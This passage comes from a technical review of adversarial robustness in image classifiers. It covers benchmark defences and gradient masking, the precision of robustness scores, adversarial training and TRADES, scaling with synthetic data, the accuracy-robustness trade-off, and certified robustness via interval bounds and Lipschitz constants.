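*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies a network after adversarial training. It calculates the mean of the values in each channel inside the network and replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself. Suppose the mean is 0.4 and the replacement range extends 0.1 in either direction. Values of 0.42 and 0.45 both become 0.4, so the gradient in this range is zero. Raising the value to 0.51 takes it out of the range and changes the output to 0.51, but the gradient inside the range doesn't reflect this change.

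Amini and colleagues add the step only after training because its zero gradients would interfere with learning. The zero gradients also interfere with attacks. The team reported a new record of 75.28% accuracy under attack, up from 73.71% for the original network. When the attack approximated the missing gradients, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original. Values outside the range still have gradients, which may be why the defence was eligible for RobustBench. RobustBench does not mark the defence's AutoAttack score as potentially unreliable.

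The neural-ODE defence adds a block that transforms the network's internal values according to a differential equation. The block is meant to make slightly different inputs settle at the same stable point. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to raise the network's accuracy from 66.58% to 71.28%. But perturbations computed with APGD for the original network also worked against the defended one, and adding them to AutoAttack's lowered its accuracy to 64.20%. The block had only made these perturbations harder to find.

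In k-Winners-Take-All, each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the output jumps and the gradient predicts these changes poorly. The defense's designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, mostly because of Square Attack. This result led AutoAttack's designers to introduce the 0.2-point warning. Restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered accuracy to 7.40%.

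Only the neural-ODE and k-Winners-Take-All entries are flagged as having a potentially unreliable AutoAttack score. Another 32 of the 99 entries, mostly older ones, are marked "unknown". The two columns agree exactly for 83 entries and differ by at most 0.13 points for another 11. AutoAttack is therefore a good test of ordinary adversarially trained networks, which make up most of the table. Agreement is weaker evidence when the design is unusual, because it may only mean that nobody has submitted a better attack.

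### How precise is a score of 74%?

Even with a perfect attack, a score would depend on which 10,000 photographs happened to be in the test set. If they are a random sample of similar photographs, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The top entry's accuracy of 73.71% on 10,000 images has a standard error of √(0.7371 × 0.2629/10,000), or 0.44 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 72.8% to 74.6%. With 1,000 images, the standard error would be 1.4 points.

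Randomness in the attack has little effect on the score. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network with four random seeds, and the standard deviation of the score was 0.016 percentage points, or one or two images. Each run took nearly 12 hours on one GPU.

MeanSparse's measured robust accuracy dropped from 75.28% to 73.10% because AutoAttack had missed perturbations for 218 of the images. The network and the images stayed the same, so sampling error cannot explain the drop.

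Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise than the individual standard errors suggest. An unusually difficult photograph is likely to lower both scores, so it has little effect on the difference between them. Only images on which the networks disagree matter. If the first network alone is robust on b images and the second alone on c images, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

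√(b + c)/n.

MeanSparse scores 0.61 points below the original network, a difference of 61 of the 10,000 test images. If the original alone is robust on 181 images and MeanSparse alone on 120, the standard error of the difference is √301/10,000, or 0.17 points. The difference is then 3.5 times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. If the networks' errors were independent, they would disagree on about 3,900 images, and the standard error would be 0.62 points, about as large as the difference.

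The ranking gives only total accuracies, so readers cannot make this calculation from it. For many entries, they can download the networks and rerun the attacks to get a result for each image. This comparison still covers only one trained copy of each design, and retraining the same design can produce a network with a different score.

### One limit, a curve or a median

RobustBench reports accuracy at a single ε, which makes ranking simple but leaves out how accuracy varies at other values of ε. The median smallest successful perturbation is another point on the curve of accuracy against ε, where accuracy falls to 50%. The table compares two invented classifiers on five images. The smallest successful perturbations are 1, 2, 9, 9 and 10 stored levels for the first classifier, and 5, 6, 7, 20 and 30 for the second.

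| Classifier | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 | Median perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% | 0% | 9/255 |
| Second | 100% | 40% | 40% | 7/255 |

The first classifier is more robust at the standard limit and has the larger median, but the second is more robust at 4/255 and 16/255. The ranking of real networks can also change with the limit, as it did for Binary ABS and the adversarially trained MNIST network between 0.3 and 0.35.

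Comparing attacks at a single perturbation limit, ε, can also be misleading. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that an attack may do well at one ε and poorly at another. The area under the curve of accuracy against ε summarises all the limits, but it depends partly on clean accuracy, so it does not fairly compare networks whose clean accuracy differs.

### The same attack in different software

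Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks and their implementations. They gave each attack up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and recorded the smallest successful perturbation. They then combined the best results from all the attacks into one curve and scored each attack by how close it came:

score = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A_best).

Here A is the area under the accuracy curve for the attack, A_best is the area under the combined curve, and A₀ is the area if no perturbation succeeded. If these areas are 0.045, 0.03 and 0.09, the score is (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.03), or 75%. An attack that always matched the best result would score 100%.

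On CIFAR-10 under L∞, targeted APGD scored highest, at 97.6%, which supports its central place in AutoAttack. FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100%, so it is worth combining several attacks.

Scores for the same attack varied widely between software libraries. For APGD under L1, which sums the absolute changes to the pixels, the original code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the version in the ART library scored 26%. *AttackBench* attributes the difference to the number of random starts, which defaults to five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller perturbations. The gap might shrink with a larger allowance, so the low score reflects a poor default for this test more than a faulty algorithm.

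An attack's original code sometimes scored lower than a library's version of it. On ImageNet under L∞, the original APGD scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used the DLR loss. Foolbox's version of one boundary attack failed on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on the perturbation, when every attack should succeed. Some attacks also had errors that made them crash.

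A statement that a network kept 60% accuracy "under APGD" is incomplete unless it also gives the library, the loss, and the numbers of steps and restarts.

### Public benchmarks for MNIST

RobustBench has no MNIST ranking. The best-known public test for that dataset is the *MNIST challenge* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), which compares attacks on one fixed, adversarially trained network. Entrants could change each pixel by up to 0.3 and had to submit perturbed versions of all 10,000 test digits. At first, the organisers published the training code but kept the network's weights secret. The best attack in that phase reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%.

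Mądry and colleagues released the weights in October 2017 and started a second table for white-box attacks. FGSM reduced accuracy to 96.36%, PGD with 100 steps reduced it to 92.52%, and PGD with 50 restarts reduced it to 89.62%. The strongest attack submitted, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. AutoAttack's figure of 88.50%, apparently for the same network, was therefore only half a percentage point too high. The table closed to new entries in May 2022.

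The challenge ranks attacks, so it cannot show which MNIST classifier is the most robust. On the AutoAttack software page, Croce and Hein list ten MNIST classifiers tested at ε = 0.3. The highest accuracy is 96.34%, and the newest network dates from 2020. They moved their CIFAR rankings to RobustBench, but there appears to be no actively updated public ranking of MNIST classifiers.

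## How robust are the best classifiers, and what raised their scores?

The best CIFAR-10 classifier in the RobustBench ranking labels 73.71% of the test images correctly under L∞ attacks of up to 8/255, while an ordinary network scores 0%. Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images that the training program recomputes as the weights change. Later gains came mainly from larger networks and millions of additional images, most of them artificial.

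### Training on perturbed images

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has perturbed every image as harmfully as the limit allows. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as

minimise over the weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

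where x is a training image, y is its label, and no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. For each batch of images, the training program:

1. adds a random perturbation within the limit to each image;
2. runs PGD against the current weights, typically with ten steps of 2/255 when the limit is 8/255;
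3. holds the perturbed images fixed and computes the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights;
4. moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss;
5. discards the perturbations and starts again with the next batch.

Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbations fixed in step 3, even though they depend on the weights. The slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the loss with δ held fixed at the worst perturbation. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the justification is approximate too.

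For adversarial training to work, the attack used has to be strong. A wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM perturbations was 95.1% accurate under FGSM, 90.3% accurate on unmodified images, and 0.0% accurate under PGD. Their PGD-trained networks were much more robust, and stronger attacks developed later lowered these networks' accuracy under attack by less than two percentage points.

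### The TRADES loss

Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it uses only perturbed images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed an alternative called TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They split the errors of a classifier under attack into images that it already gets wrong and images that it gets right until someone perturbs them. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, these shares are 12.9% and 43.1%. The TRADES loss has one term for each:

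cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the unmodified image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a list of probabilities p is from another list q by summing pₖ · ln(pₖ/qₖ) over the classes. It is zero when the lists are the same.

Suppose a perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-class problem. The cross-entropy on the unmodified image is 0.105, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.226. With β = 5, the total loss is 0.105 + 5 × 0.226 = 1.24, most of which comes from the change in the prediction. A smaller β puts more emphasis on accuracy on unmodified images.

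The second term penalizes differences between the network's answers before and after the perturbation. Because it does not contain the label, unlabelled photographs are useful for training.

### What it costs

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measure training compute in forward passes through the network. An ordinary training step takes about three, because the backward pass uses as much compute as two forward passes. Each PGD step takes two, because a backward pass that computes only the input gradient uses half as much compute, so ten PGD steps take 20. TRADES needs one more pass to get the outputs for the unmodified images and about six to compute the final loss and update the weights. The total is 27, or nine times the compute of an ordinary step.

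Researchers have tried to avoid this extra computation by using a single attack step. Such training can suddenly fail, as it did for the FGSM-trained network, and this is called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that fails in about half of its runs. With the safeguard, all four runs succeeded, and a small network called ResNet-18 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. An early fast method scored 43.21% on a similar network. A multi-step method still did better in the 2026 comparison, but it took several times as much computation.

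### From 0% to 73.71%

The table shows the progress of the CIFAR-10 record, using some of the main entries in RobustBench. Apart from TRADES and the two papers already described, the entries come from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). All the networks are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks. In a label such as "34-10", the first number is the number of layers and the second is the width relative to a basic version.

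| Entry | Additional images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | None | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Unlabeled Data* | Unlabelled photographs | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | Unlabelled photographs | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
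| *Generated Data* | 100 million synthetic | 70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 50 million synthetic | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The steps in the table usually combine several changes. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) criticizes the ranking because its entries differ in network, training budget and synthetic data, which makes it hard to tell how much the training algorithm contributed. The full ranking does include some entries that are more alike.

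TRADES scored nine points more than Mądry and colleagues with the same type of network, but some of that gain may have come from stopping training at a better time. Adversarially trained networks suffer from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as training continues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a ResNet-18 trained with ten PGD steps, whose robust test accuracy jumped when the weight updates were first made smaller, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through 50,000 images), and then declined. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) used PGD training without the TRADES loss, stopped early and reached 53.42%. Its network was twice as wide, so the comparison is not exact, but the result shows that the TRADES loss was not the only way to get past 53%.

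Increasing network size helped much more with additional training photographs. In *Uncovering the Limits*, going from a 34-20 network to a 70-16 network raised robust accuracy only from 56.82% to 57.14% without additional photographs, while going from 28-10 to 70-16 with them raised it from 62.76% to 65.87%. The additional photographs raised the 70-16 network's robust accuracy by 8.7 points. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' theory that learning to be robust requires more data than learning to be accurate.

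### Images made by generative models

Later researchers replaced the outside photographs with images from generative models, which they could train on CIFAR-10 itself. The most successful kind, the diffusion model, learns to remove noise from images. It can then produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues varied the mix of real and synthetic training images for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches and learns which patches to combine. When trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, the network had a clean accuracy of 77.16% and an accuracy of 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine synthetic images for every real one, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Training on synthetic images alone gave almost the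 same result, 94.41% and 73.56%.

It is somewhat surprising that these images help so much, because the generative model was trained only on photographs already available to the classifier. They probably help because millions of varied images are harder to memorise than 50,000, so the classifier overfits less.

Better image quality is the usual explanation for the jump in 2023. With the same 28-10 network, 100 million images from 2021 gave 63.38% robust accuracy, while 20 million from a newer diffusion model gave 67.31%. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that quality is the most important factor. They point to earlier evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. They also found that a network trained with synthetic images concentrated the information it needed in fewer directions of its internal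 representation. It kept 99% of its clean accuracy with 11 directions, while a network trained without synthetic images needed 14. The difference is small and doesn't rule out image quality as a cause.

Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier to make its internal values for a perturbed image resemble the diffusion model's internal values for a slightly noisy version of the original. The table gives their results for several amounts of synthetic data.

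| Synthetic images | Network | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 55.27% | 57.71% | 89.18% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.35% | 64.09% | 92.32% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.86% | 93.17% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 71.31% | 72.03% | 95.13% |

Robust accuracy improves most without synthetic images, which suggests that the benefits of the two uses of the diffusion model partly overlap. Clean accuracy also rose in every row, by 4.6 points in the first and 0.8 in the last.

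*FastAT Benchmark* cites evidence that training on the large synthetic datasets can bias estimates of robustness upwards, so the scores may also be slightly too high.

### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more images could solve the problem. In more than 230 runs, they trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of their generative models, which differed in quality. Almost every image appeared only once in a training run.

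They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and 0 would be a perfect match. Their seven sources ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

loss = A/Nʳ + B/Dˢ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants found by fitting. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. To account for image quality, they multiplied B and E by powers of (1 + FID). In the fitted formula, the remaining loss is 0.48 for perfect synthetic images and 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76. The formula also predicted the results for two sources of images left out of the fit.

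According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, the best network would have about nine times as many weights and would train on about 11 times as many images. The 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same computation, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, raised the score from 70.69% to 71.59%. Another network, trained without any real photographs, reached 71.7%.

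Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ operations for their best classifier. They generated 300 million different images, reused some of them to make 500 million training examples, and mixed in one real image for every seven synthetic ones. The classifier's error is 6.3% without an attack, and perturbations within the limit add another 20.0 percentage points. Both figures are less than half those for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

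The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured human performance at about 90% too. Matching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, which they estimate would take 25,000 high-end processors of the time about 3,000 years.

The estimate of 10³⁰ operations extrapolates to about four billion times the compute of the largest run used in the fit, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations by the paper's own formula. A small error in the exponents would change the estimate enormously. It also applies to WideResNets trained with one version of TRADES, and a more efficient method could follow a different curve. Still, the forecast gives good reason to doubt that anyone will reach 90% just by scaling up the current approach.

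### When the image no longer matches its label

The predicted plateau could be an artefact of the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best classifier got wrong. Three team members labelled these images and recorded whether their confidence was high or low. GPT-4, which can read images, also labelled them. The three people then labelled the original versions.

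On average, the people correctly labelled 64% of the attacked images that the classifier got wrong, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. If both also labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, the people's accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46% and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. They also say that about 10% of images no longer fit their labels, but that figure is the average human error rate. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants and the classifier chose the same wrong class.

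Removing the 727 invalid images raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, which is still about 17 points below the estimated 96.46% for people.

The trial supports the claim that an L∞ limit of 8/255 can change what a small photograph appears to show. Exactly how often this happens is much less certain, because the participants were three of the researchers and the images were unusually difficult. The participants' accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the originals. Roughly 300 to 400 of the average participant's 954 errors might therefore have occurred without any attack.

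The list of invalid images is also specific to one classifier, because AutoAttack computed the perturbations against that network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations made for robust networks fooled people more easily than those made for ordinary networks. A weaker classifier would produce a different list, so removing the same 727 images from every classifier's test would be unfair.

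### Has anyone scored higher?

The entry by Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026. In October, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of classifiers with provable robustness, called it the state of the art in robustness to attacks. Several papers report higher scores.

The strongest candidate is a large vision transformer by Wu and colleagues. They report 74.97% robust accuracy in the abstract and 74.94% in the detailed results, with 95.76% clean accuracy. They tested it with AutoAttack at the usual perturbation limit, and an ordinary vision transformer uses no randomness. The network had 302 million weights and trained for 10,000 epochs, or 500 million examples, the same number as the record holder. Its 50 million different synthetic images were fewer than the record holder's and of slightly lower quality.

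This transformer was not in the RobustBench ranking in April 2026, so its score has not had the same outside check. The design gives no particular reason to distrust it. If the result holds, the transformer beats the official record by about 1.2 points in robust accuracy and 2.1 points in clean accuracy. It would also suggest that the forecast based on WideResNets is too pessimistic for other kinds of network.

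*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to each image and then smooths it with a filter that preserves edges. Combined with adversarial training, this gave 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack but 73.00% under a version that averages over the random noise. The second figure is more reliable for a random defence, and it is below the official record. The network was about half the size of the record holder's and trained on a sixth as many different synthetic images, so the method may still save computation.

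Some of that saving may come from weak baselines. Stalder and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published scores of undefended versions of their networks. They got 64.40% for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million synthetic images, where RobustBench lists 67.31%. Their preprocessing raised this to 70.9% under the averaging attack, which is 6.5 points above their baseline but only 3.6 above the published one. They also suspect that the filter masks some gradients, although it still helped under an attack they designed to avoid this.

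*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports the highest score, 76.4%. Wang replaced the last layer of the record-holding network with one that compares an image's internal values with a typical example of each class and chooses the closest. The new layer builds these examples partly from the network's provisional answers for the current batch of images, so the answer for one image can depend on the others in the batch.

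Wang acknowledges that this design obfuscates gradients, and therefore attacked two substitute versions of the network and added Square Attack to the tests. In the same tests, the original network scored 74.1%, slightly above its official figure. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Like the random classifier that scored 76.10% in September 2026, this one needs independent testing before its score can count as a record.

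### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* measures how much less accurate robust classifiers are on unmodified images than "vanilla" classifiers, which are trained without perturbations. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in the L∞ ranking label an average of 87.49% of unmodified images correctly. The best vanilla classifier labels 99.50% correctly, a gap of 12.01 points.

That comparison overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers also have better designs, and some were first trained on huge collections of other photographs. *VanillaBench* compares each robust classifier with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and finds an average gap of 7.59 points, or 7.92 points for the 41 classifiers with an exact match.

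The gap in clean accuracy is smaller for the best classifiers. The ten with the highest scores under AutoAttack average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. *VanillaBench* ranks them by raw AutoAttack scores, so MeanSparse comes first despite its lower score under a stronger attack. This has little effect on the gap, because MeanSparse and the network it modifies differ by only 0.08 points on unmodified images.

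Some captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. One states that no robust CIFAR-10 classifier exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the average is 87.49%. Another gives the gap for exact matches as 4.8 to 7.8 points, while the table gives 2.18 to 15.76. The tables are the better source because they agree with the accuracies in the public ranking.

Training on additional images has considerably reduced the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robust training. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 96.0%, according to *VanillaBench*. The robust version trained with unlabelled photographs in 2019 was 6.3 points below this, and the version trained with 20 million synthetic images in 2023 was 3.6 points below it. The 2023 version was also nearly eight points more robust than the 2019 version.

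Raising the setting β in TRADES should increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer trained with 50 million synthetic images.

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Raising β from 2 to 3 led this network to classify nine more test images correctly under attack, but 86 fewer unmodified ones. Above β = 3, both robust and clean accuracy fell.

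Another way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness is to combine an ordinary network with a robust one. MixedNUTS does this and has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy in RobustBench.

### Is the cost unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the data can make some loss of clean accuracy unavoidable for a robust classifier. Their example has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and a small perturbation cannot change that feature. Many weak features are each only slightly correlated with the label.

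Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 makes each class look like the other, so the same rule is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

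This holds for any classifier, however much training data it has, because after the attack an example with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unmodified example of the other class with an incorrect one. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on unmodified data. Examples with an incorrect strong feature make up 5% of that data, so it can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the attacked examples with a correct strong feature right, which limits its robust accuracy to 0.2 × 95% = 19%.

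The proof applies to the invented data, and CIFAR-10 may be different. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the L∞ distance between CIFAR-10 images with different labels. The closest pair in the training set was 0.21 apart, or about 54 stored levels. Changing both images by up to 8 levels per pixel could bring them only 16 levels closer, so a function that labels all these images correctly and robustly must exist. A network might still be unable to learn that function from 50,000 examples, and the function might do poorly on new images. But together with the gains from synthetic data, this result suggests that much of the measured loss of accuracy comes from the training methods and the shortage of data.

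In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for the weak features in real photographs. They proposed that images contain patterns that predict the class but that people do not use. An ordinary network learns these patterns because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can change them with a small perturbation. Adversarial training discourages the network from using them, which would explain the loss of clean accuracy.

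Their main experiment used CIFAR-10:

1. They took each training image and chose a different class at random.
2. They added a small L2 perturbation, of length at most 0.5, that made an ordinary network choose that class.
3. They relabelled the image with the chosen class, so that a picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

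Nearly all the new training labels would look wrong to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must have contained information about what real cats and dogs look like.

In a harder version of the experiment, every image of one class received the same new label, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that learned from the visible animals would then call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong, but the new network was still 43.7% accurate. This version is therefore stronger evidence than the random one, despite its lower accuracy. In a published discussion of the paper, Gabriel Goh found that some patterns that survive perturbation could have leaked into the random version, but not into this one.

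In the same discussion, Preetum Nakkiran showed that some perturbations do not rely on useful patterns. He constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and found that networks trained on the perturbed images learned little about real photographs. Such perturbations exploit a flaw in a particular network. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues therefore shows that useful patterns can cause adversarial examples, but not that they are the only cause.

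A more recent proposal is that networks pack more patterns into their internal values than they have room to keep separate, so that changing one pattern disturbs others. Huang and colleagues tested a prediction of this idea on ImageNet by training a second network to break a classifier's internal values into a small number of separate patterns. This was easier for classifiers trained with images from a diffusion model, and easier still for those that also learned from the diffusion model's internal values. These classifiers were also more robust, but the experiment does not show whether better separation caused the robustness.

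## What can be proved about every perturbation below the limit?

For many images, a mathematical proof can rule out every adversarial perturbation within a stated limit, including those that no attack has found. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. In a June 2026 comparison at the usual L∞ limits, the best certified accuracy was about 94% on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 73.71%.

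### Proved, broken or undecided

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because even a long attack tries just a few thousand of the perturbations within the limit. A proof has to cover them all. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* that certified accuracy is a lower bound, because an image may be robust even if nobody can prove it.

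*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports results for a small CIFAR-10 network at an L2 limit of 0.141. A proof showed that no perturbation below this limit could change 46.1% of the network's answers. Attacks changed at least 33.4%, and the other 20.5% are undecided.

Given enough time, complete verifiers can determine for every image whether any perturbation below the limit changes its classification. This problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and the verifiers' running time grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. Faster methods never wrongly certify an image as robust if their assumptions hold, but they fail to certify some robust images.

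A certificate proves that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. As *Lipschitz Thinking* notes, a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified range, and some certified MNIST models keep their answer even when a permitted change alters which digit the image shows.

On binarised MNIST, a threshold undid every permitted change, which made the proof trivial. In ordinary networks, the changes reach later layers, so a proof has to track them from layer to layer.

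### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with the range of values it may take, then computes a range for every later value in the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) credits the method to Gowal and colleagues. For a weighted sum, the midpoint of the new range is the weighted sum of the old midpoints. The new half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of the corresponding weight. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

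Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and ε is 0.1. The network has two hidden units with inputs

a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂ − 0.9,

and the correct class leads the only other class by

2 · ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) + 0.2.

| Value | Middle | Half-width | Range | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | – |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | – |
| a | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
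| b | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |

Without a perturbation, the lead is 0.5. The intervals guarantee only that it is at least 2 × 0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the proof fails, even though the image is robust because the lead never falls below 0.1. The bound is too low because the interval calculation combines the lowest value of a, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest value of b, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no single image has both. At ε = 0.05, the guaranteed lead is 0.2, and the proof succeeds.

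A better bound tracks how b depends on the pixels. The ReLU applied to b is "unstable", meaning it can be on or off within the range. Between b = −0.1 and b = 0.3, the ReLU's output never exceeds the straight line 0.75 · (b + 0.1). Replacing the ReLU with this line gives a lead of at least 0.05, which is enough for a proof. Treating the on and off cases separately gives the exact answer, a lead of at least 0.4 when the ReLU is off and at least 0.1 when it is on. But each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so 30 units could produce more than a billion. Current verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, combine straight-line bounds with splitting into cases.

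The ranges tend to widen with every layer, so intervals work well only on networks trained to keep them narrow. Certified training computes the worst logits that the intervals allow and adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss for them. Intervals are loose bounds, but training with tighter straight-line bounds has produced worse networks. Some researchers attribute this to a less smooth loss, which is harder to minimise.

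Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine the interval loss with a form of adversarial training. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" network on PGD perturbations. A second network with the same design then minimises

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x + δ) + α · (interval loss),

where PGD computes δ against the student. The KL term pulls the student's probabilities for the perturbed image towards the teacher's probabilities for the original. Lowering α improves clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. It also improves certified accuracy up to a point, after which the proofs start to fail and certified accuracy collapses.

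### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the image by any distance moves the list of scores by at most L times that distance. When both distances are measured under L2, this bound gives a safe radius.

Suppose the highest score leads the second-highest by g. The lead shrinks fastest if the top score falls by some amount t and the second rises by t. It then shrinks by 2t, while the list of scores moves a distance of √(t² + t²) = √2 · t. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 times the distance the scores move, which is at most L times the length of the perturbation. After a perturbation δ, the lead is at least

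g − √2 · L · (L2 length of δ),

so the answer cannot change while the length of δ is below

r = g / (√2 · L).

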